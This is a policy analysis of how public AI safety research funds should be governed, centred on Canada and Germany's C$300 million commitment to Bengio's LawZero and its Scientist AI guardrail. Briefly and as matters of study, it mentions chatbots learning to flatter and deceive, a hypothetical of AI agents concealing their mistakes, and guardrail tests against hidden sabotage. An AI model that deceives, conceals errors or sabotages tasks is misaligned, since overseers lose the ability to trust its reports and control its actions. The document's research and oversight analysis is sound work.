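An audit is much less useful if nobody has defined success. The National Audit Office found that the British government had no clear criteria for judging whether the Green Investment Bank had achieved its environmental aims. Ministers decided to sell it anyway. An outside evaluation they had commissioned was ready in August 2015, but they published it only in November 2017, three months after the sale was complete.

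The auditors also questioned how much the government had gained. The price was £186 million more than taxpayers had put in, before subtracting financing costs of around £60 million. The sale cut the government's preferred measure of debt by £1.6 billion, but a broader measure, which also counts the value of what the government gave up, improved by only £201 million. Officials' central estimate was that a slower sale would have raised £63 million more, although it could have raised less.

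Auditors can check a research fund's procedures long before its results are in. When congressional auditors examined the Health Effects Institute in 1986, it had completed only four of its 49 projects, but they could already assess its structure and internal controls. The founders of a safety fund should publish its criteria for success at the start, and give the national auditor the right to publish its findings before ministers sell, merge or close the fund.

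### Capture by experts and grantees

These protections move power from ministers and companies to scientists, who have interests of their own. They may prefer projects that resemble their work, or give grants to people who will later review the scientists' own applications. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin found that after prominent medical researchers died early, newcomers published more in their fields, often with highly cited papers that drew on different ideas. The prominent researchers had apparently discouraged outsiders, whether or not they meant to.

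Some critics think one school of thought already dominates AI safety. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that ideas from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk are foundational to the field. Effective altruists try to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. They say the community around these ideas sustains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions, and that its members carry its views into companies and policy.

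Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a harsher criticism in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). They trace the ideas behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that AGI's supporters use the language of safety to avoid responsibility for harm to marginalised groups. They would rather researchers build systems for well-defined tasks, because engineers can test such systems properly. A fund that adopted their view would pay for very little research on controlling superhuman AI.

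Jan Brauner and Alan Chan replied to the wider complaint in TIME in 2023, arguing that society can address present and future harms together and that some of the same measures help with both. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). These experiments measured public concern, but a grant budget is fixed, so money given to one project isn't available for another.

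The origin of an idea also doesn't show whether it is true, and many computer scientists worry about catastrophic risks without belonging to these movements. A more serious problem for a fund is that reviewers may favor proposals from their own school. Suppose eight of ten reviewers belong to one school. They give its proposals 80 points and rival proposals 60, while the other two reviewers do the opposite. The majority school's proposals average 76 points and the others average 64, so the majority school wins every grant even if all the proposals are equally good.

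Agencies that give a few experts a lot of discretion face a different form of this problem. ARIA lets programme directors design whole programmes, and David Dalrymple designed its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme around his idea of using mathematical proofs to make AI safe. This discretion lets an agency back an unusual idea that a committee would reject, but the agency then needs several directors with different ideas.

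A legislature can decide openly which harms the fund should address, including whether discrimination is one of them, and leave the choice of projects to scientists. Giving ministers control over individual grants would replace one kind of capture with another. Reviewers should serve limited terms, and some should come from fields such as computer security, statistics and law. The fund could reserve a fifth of its budget for a second panel whose members disagree with the first about AI risk. Some of that money would go to weaker projects, but the fund would be less likely to reject a good idea for being unpopular.

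### A minimum for small and large funds

A fund that gives away £20 million a year can operate inside an existing research agency, because it has too little money to swing elections and a separate legal body would be expensive. The main risk is that it will depend on a few companies and experts. Politicians have much more reason to try to control a fund with £1 billion to invest, as the evidence on lending by state banks suggests, but such a fund can also afford stronger protections. It does not need developers' money, and its managers should not hold shares in companies it might finance.

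| Protection | Small grant fund | Large investment fund |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Separate budget and written mandate inside a research agency | Statutory corporation, with new legislation needed to sell it or move its business |
| Board | Selection panel with fixed terms | Nine members with staggered terms, and dismissal only for stated reasons |
| Ministerial direction | None over individual grants | General directions only, published with the board's reply |
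| Length of funding | Five years, extended by a year each year | Capital set aside by law |
| Caps on contributors | 5 percent from one company and 20 percent from all companies | No money from frontier developers |
| Pooling | All company money in a common budget | Not needed |
| Conflicts of interest | Public register, no vote for people with a financial interest, and a second review panel | The same, plus a one-year wait before staff join a company they dealt with |
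| Publication | Every grant and result, with short delays for security flaws | Every investment, its amount and its main terms, plus all safety test results |
| Computing | Guaranteed hours on a public supercomputer | Its own machines or a long lease |
| Audit | Yearly accounts and an outside review in the third year | National auditor, with tests of success published at launch |

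## Judging a funded programme: the LawZero commitment

On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit in Montréal. The Alignment Project's average grant is about £450,000, or C$810,000 at C$1.80 to the pound, so C$300 million would pay for about 370 grants of that size. The two governments chose instead to back one team and one idea. Whether that was sensible depends on the strength of the idea, the terms of the award, and whether the governments will stop paying if the idea fails.

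### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio thinks that training chatbots to imitate and please people can teach them to flatter and deceive. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero's alternative, Scientist AI, learns from statements marked as true or false. Bengio and others argued in a June 2026 paper that this makes the system "epistemically honest".

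Bengio and colleagues had set out the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The system's world model proposes theories that could explain the available data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Neither is supposed to have goals. As a guardrail, the system would estimate the chance that another AI's planned action will cause harm, and block the action if that chance is too high.

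The mathematical support for the guardrail comes from *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), also by Bengio and colleagues. They propose that the guardrail should rely on a cautious theory, which is the theory with the largest value of

probability of the theory × chance of harm that the theory predicts

Suppose three theories fit the data.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
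|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 9% | 50% | 0.045 |
| C | 1% | 100% | 0.01 |

Adding the products gives an average risk of 5.6 percent. A guardrail that blocks actions with a risk above 10 percent would allow the action if it used this average. Under the cautious rule, it would use theory B's estimate of 50 percent and block the action.

With enough independent data, the true theory becomes the most probable one. The cautious theory is then no more probable than the true theory, but the product of its probability and its predicted chance of harm is at least as large. Its predicted chance of harm therefore can't be lower, so the guardrail may overestimate the danger but won't underestimate it.

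This guarantee holds only if the true theory is among the candidates and the system calculates the probabilities correctly. Nobody can list every theory about what an AI agent might do on a company's network. Someone also has to define harm. Bengio and colleagues tried the method on a simple simulated problem and said that using it in practical guardrails was an open problem.

A system without goals of its own can also help a user cause harm. The user could ask which of 1,000 plans for a cyberattack is most likely to work, then have another program carry out that plan. To prevent this, LawZero would need access controls and refusals, much as other AI developers do.

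LawZero hasn't settled on a product. Its vice-president Catherine Saine told Patriquin that the immediate goal is a guardrail for existing models, and that LawZero might eventually build an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude. These papers are a reason to fund experiments, but they don't show that a large Scientist AI would work or be safer than its rivals.

### The amount and the terms

News reports differ on the amount. BetaKit reported that LawZero had "secured" C$300 million, but LawZero (2026) announced "up to" that amount. LawZero's German announcement (2026) gives the sum in US dollars in the headline and Canadian dollars in the text. The Canadian figure is almost certainly right, because it matches the English announcement and the national shares reported in the press.

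Germany will pay half, or €100 million, according to an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute's *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reports C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany, which it converts to more than C$160 million, so the two shares come to more than C$310 million. Most likely, someone rounded the German share or the total. If Germany has fixed its share in euros, exchange rates could matter more than the rounding. A 10 percent fall in the euro would cut the value of €100 million from C$160 million to C$144 million.

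The words "up to" make the sum a maximum, but LawZero doesn't explain in its announcement what would lead the governments to pay less. They might reimburse approved costs, and would then pay only C$200 million if those costs came to that much. They might also hold back money until LawZero reaches a milestone or a parliament approves the next budget.

LawZero doesn't name the financial instrument either. The Government of Canada's public register, *Grants and Contributions*, lists the type of agreement, its length and the expected results for each recipient, so an entry for LawZero would answer part of this question. An organisation that qualifies for a grant usually doesn't have to account for how it spends the money, but a contribution comes with conditions and the government can audit the spending. For a sum this large, a contribution would protect the public better.

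The payment schedule will determine what LawZero can attempt. Patriquin reported in July that LawZero had about 40 staff and hoped to have 100 within a year and well over 300 later. If the governments paid C$300 million evenly over five years, LawZero would get C$60 million a year. At an assumed annual cost of C$250,000 per employee, 100 staff would leave C$35 million a year for computing, enough to run about 1,000 AI chips all year at C$4 per chip hour. A staff of 300 would cost C$75 million a year, more than the entire annual payment. If the payments were spread over ten years, even 100 staff would leave only C$5 million a year for computing.

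The announcement leaves other terms open that would affect LawZero's independence:

| Open question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Who decides whether LawZero has earned the next payment? | A minister could use the decision to influence its research |
| Can either government delay a publication? | Other developers could lose access to safety results that the public paid for |
| Who owns the results? | LawZero could give one company exclusive use of them |
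| What happens if one government withdraws? | The other would have to pay more or accept a smaller programme |

### Need and the choice of recipient

The case for public money is fairly strong. Delaney and colleagues counted leading AI companies' papers in 2024 and found very little on safety by design. Donors had given LawZero more than US$35 million by the time it won a grant from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. At C$1.40 to the US dollar, that is C$49 million, which would pay 100 staff for about two years but leave nothing for computing. Donors could therefore fund theory and small prototypes, but probably not large-scale training.

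Private investors might have paid for some of the work. Patriquin cites a forecast by Precedence Research, a market research firm, that worldwide sales of products for AI trust, risk and security will reach US$21 billion by 2035. But a forecast for the whole market is weak evidence that one unproven method will sell. Investors would also want a company they could own shares in. LawZero's executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that his team would celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product, but investors would lose their money if that happened.

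Ministers chose LawZero before they announced a budget. In February 2026, they named its work as a possible area of cooperation between Canada and Germany (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Days later, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said his government had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* that LawZero couldn't yet say how much money it wanted.

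The governments announced the sum seven months later, which is quick for a joint programme. But ministers didn't mention a competition or an independent scientific review in these announcements. Few groups could have proposed the same design, which is some excuse for not holding an open competition. Canada and Germany could still have asked outside scientists to compare LawZero with other approaches, such as ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. Canada had already funded research through a competition when it joined Britain in paying for the Alignment Project (Government of Canada, 2025).

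The award also depends heavily on one organisation. Bengio's 2023 proposal for several public laboratories would have spread the risk that one team makes a basic mistake. A single laboratory can afford larger experiments, but it should have to show that it needs them.

### Mandate, instrument and leverage

LawZero's work on guardrails and on understanding AI's risks fits the model mandate for a safety fund. LawZero also hopes to speed up science, which could be very valuable but is a different purpose. If it had C$20 million to spend on either testing its guardrail or making Scientist AI better at designing drugs, a safety mandate would require it to test the guardrail.

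Germany has earmarked its share for research and development at LawZero's new German site, according to a digital ministry statement reported by Unternehmen-Heute. LawZero plans to open an office in Berlin but build its computing infrastructure in Canada. If Germany won't pay for computers in Canada, Canada's C$150 million, or C$30 million a year over five years, may have to cover both those computers and most of the Montréal staff. LawZero would then have to pay salaries in Montréal first and train its models with whatever was left, even if the Berlin office had more money than it could use well.

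Non-repayable grants or contributions would suit this work, because LawZero has no shares to sell and no reliable income for repaying a loan.

The commitment has attracted little additional money so far. If C$300 million of public money and C$49 million of donations are the only funding, the total is about 1.16 times the public contribution (349 / 300). Even this overstates the leverage, because the donors gave their money before the governments announced theirs. The donations did more to attract public money than the reverse, since they paid for the team that the governments later chose to fund. Solomon said no country could undertake such a project alone, so Canada and Germany may each have persuaded the other to contribute.

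### LawZero's ties to companies

LawZero's claim to be insulated from market pressure has some basis. It is a non-profit, so it has no shareholders to demand a profit. Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, chairs its board, which LawZero describes as independent. The board and advisory council also include former New Zealand prime minister Jacinda Ardern, former Swedish prime minister Stefan Löfven and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. None of these people leads an AI company.

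The board's independence has limits. Valérie Pisano, another of the leaders LawZero names, runs Mila, the research institute Bengio founded and where LawZero began. Her experience is useful, but she shouldn't vote on agreements between the two organisations. Most of the other named leaders are better qualified to resist political pressure than to check a mathematical proof, so LawZero also needs independent scientific reviewers.

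NVIDIA is one of LawZero's donors. LawZero does not say how much NVIDIA gave, and a donation that made up a small share of the budget would be unlikely to give NVIDIA much power. But NVIDIA could also profit if LawZero spends its computing budget on NVIDIA chips. Outsiders should therefore ask LawZero for its reasons if it chooses a method that needs more chips over an equally safe one that needs fewer.

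Two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C, will build and supply LawZero's computing infrastructure. Having its own machines would make LawZero less dependent on AI companies for computing credits, but a requirement to use Canadian suppliers could raise the price. If LawZero spent C$180 million on computing and the Canadian suppliers charged 15 percent more than equally secure foreign ones, it could have bought the same computing abroad for about C$157 million. The other C$23 million of the safety budget would go to industrial policy. Publishing the competing bids would show whether LawZero paid such a premium.

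LawZero may also come to depend on customers. Saine told Patriquin that LawZero might work with companies such as Cohere, a Toronto developer, to build its methods into their models. A customer might press LawZero to make the guardrail less strict, because every false alarm interrupts the customer's service. LawZero could reduce this pressure by publishing the test results for every version it sells, including how many dangerous actions each version misses.

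LawZero could still change direction later, even though it is a non-profit. OpenAI also began as a non-profit, in 2015, and created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money for computing. The governments could require LawZero to get their consent before moving publicly funded staff, models or patents into a commercial company, and to license its safety methods to every developer on the same terms.

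### Pressure from governments

LawZero's claim to be insulated from government pressure is now much weaker. In the same example, public money would make up 86 percent of its C$349 million. If the governments halved their commitment, LawZero would have to raise three times as much as donors had already given to replace the lost money.

The ministers' talk of jobs and sovereignty reflects policies that predate the award. In December 2025, Canadian and German ministers set up a digital alliance. *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (Government of Canada, 2025) said the alliance would "enhance productivity for both countries". Bengio used similar language in LawZero's announcement, where he said the funding would improve "both nations' technological sovereignty". He may well believe this, and one sentence is no evidence that ministers have changed his research.

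Sovereignty can also help safety, because a laboratory in Canada or Germany can continue its work even if American companies refuse access to their models or the American government stops its own institute from publishing. But ministers who want a national success may give LawZero too much time to rescue a failing idea, or push it to release a product too early.

Canada's wider AI policy creates another conflict. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* sets a target of raising the share of businesses using AI from 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034, and presents trust as a way to get there. It also promises to support "Canadian champions". Suppose LawZero finds in 2028 that Cohere's agents often conceal their mistakes. Publishing this would help customers, but it could slow adoption and embarrass a company the government promotes. LawZero's independence would depend on whether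 it could publish the result without risking its next payment.

The ministers' statements aren't evidence of political capture, but the governments could make capture harder by setting the conditions for payment in advance and publishing the funding agreement. Having two government funders helps prevent capture only if each would keep paying when the other objected to a finding.

### Howell's study of energy research grants

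In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Sabrina Howell found a good way to measure additionality for small companies. She studied research grants that the US Department of Energy gave over about 30 years to thousands of young and small energy technology firms.

Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, and the budget determined how many won. Suppose a competition had ten applicants and money for two awards. The firms in second and third place may have been nearly equal, but only one got a grant. Howell compared firms just above and just below the award line across many such competitions. In a simple form, her method is

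outcome = a + τ × award + b × distance from the award line + error

The award variable is 1 for winners and 0 for the others. The term with b allows for higher-ranked firms tending to do better even without a grant. The remaining jump at the line, τ, is the estimated effect of the grant.

A grant of $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital, from 10 to 19 percent. It also led to more patents and higher revenue, especially for firms that had trouble raising money. Howell concluded that the grants worked mainly by paying for prototypes, which let investors see whether a technology was practical. Giving such grants to 100 firms would cost $15 million and lead about nine more of them to get venture capital.

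Winners could later compete for a second grant of about $1 million. Howell found no measurable effect of these larger grants on venture capital. More than a third of the firms with a small grant never applied for a large one, partly because some successful firms had already found investors.

These results support testing ideas cheaply before spending a lot on them, but they don't show that large grants for safety research are ineffective. An energy company with a good prototype can sell shares, whereas LawZero can't. Venture capital funding is also a poor measure of safety.

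The Alignment Project had hundreds of applicants, so it could use Howell's method, but it would probably need several rounds of grants. Suppose reviewers later judged that 30 percent of 20 projects just above the funding line had produced an important result, compared with 15 percent of 20 rejected teams. The standard error of that 15-percentage-point difference is about 13 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

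The method can't work for LawZero because Canada and Germany made a single large award, so there is no award line and no group of similar unfunded laboratories to compare it with. If LawZero succeeds, its supporters can credit the C$300 million, and critics can reply that Bengio would have found the money elsewhere.

### Milestones for a single award

Without a comparison group, the governments can still learn whether the research itself works. They could divide the money into stages and agree on a test for each before LawZero starts it. A possible plan for the C$300 million would be:

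| Stage | Maximum payment | Result required for the next payment |
|---|---|---|
| Small models | C$40 million | Scientist AI gives more accurate probabilities than equally capable ordinary models |
| Guardrail trial | C$80 million | It catches 90 percent of hidden sabotage attempts, with at most one false alarm per 100,000 harmless actions |
| Large models | C$180 million | No further payment, but an outside team checks whether the safety advantage remains |

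The expected public cost is

C₁ + p₁C₂ + p₁p₂C₃

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are the payments and p₁ and p₂ are the chances of passing the first two tests. If LawZero has a 60 percent chance of passing the first test and then a 50 percent chance of passing the second, the expected cost is 40 + (0.6 × 80) + (0.3 × 180) = C$142 million. The governments would still pay for the large models if the earlier work succeeded.

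Staging the funding has drawbacks. Good researchers may turn down a job that could disappear in a year, and computing suppliers give better prices for long contracts. LawZero might also concentrate on passing the tests instead of making its system safer. The governments could guarantee salaries for two years and make only the larger computing purchases depend on results. They could also let outsiders choose the hidden tests.

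Rare failures are especially difficult to measure. If a guardrail makes no mistakes in n independent tests, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean tests, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean tests. Those results apply only to situations like the ones tested, and an attacker will look for different ones.

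### Outside replication and stopping rules

An outside team should also judge LawZero's results. It should receive LawZero's code, training data and models, repeat the main experiments and try to break the guardrail. If the governments set aside 5 percent of the money for this, the team would have C$15 million, enough to train its own small versions of the models. It might find, for example, that Scientist AI's answers seem more honest only because LawZero chose easier questions.

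Independent reviewers will be hard to find because Bengio has worked with or advised many people in the field. Statisticians and computer security researchers could do much of the checking. Canada and Germany should choose the team jointly and let it publish without their approval or LawZero's.

A stopping rule sets out in advance which results would end the funding. Without one, ministers who praised the programme have a reason to keep funding it after it fails. But a rule that is too strict could end a good programme because of one unlucky test. Suppose a test misses a real safety advantage 20 percent of the time. If one failure ended the programme, a good design would have a 20 percent chance of losing its funding. Requiring two failures in a row on independent tests would reduce that chance to 4 percent.

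The more patient rule, which stops a programme only after two failures in a row, lets more bad programmes continue. If a design has no advantage and each test wrongly passes it 10 percent of the time, it has a 90 percent chance of failing one test but only an 81 percent chance of failing two in a row. The patient rule still makes sense in the first stage, because another round of small experiments is cheap. Before spending C$180 million on large models, the governments should require LawZero to pass two independent tests.

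They should also stop or redesign the programme if Scientist AI develops goals of its own, or if ordinary models become equally safe at a much lower cost. An independent panel should judge whether either has happened and publish its reasons, so that ministers can't use the rule to punish researchers for an awkward finding. Paying 100 staff for six months would cost C$12.5 million. If the governments set that amount aside for closing the programme, researchers would have time to publish what went wrong and less reason to hide a failure.
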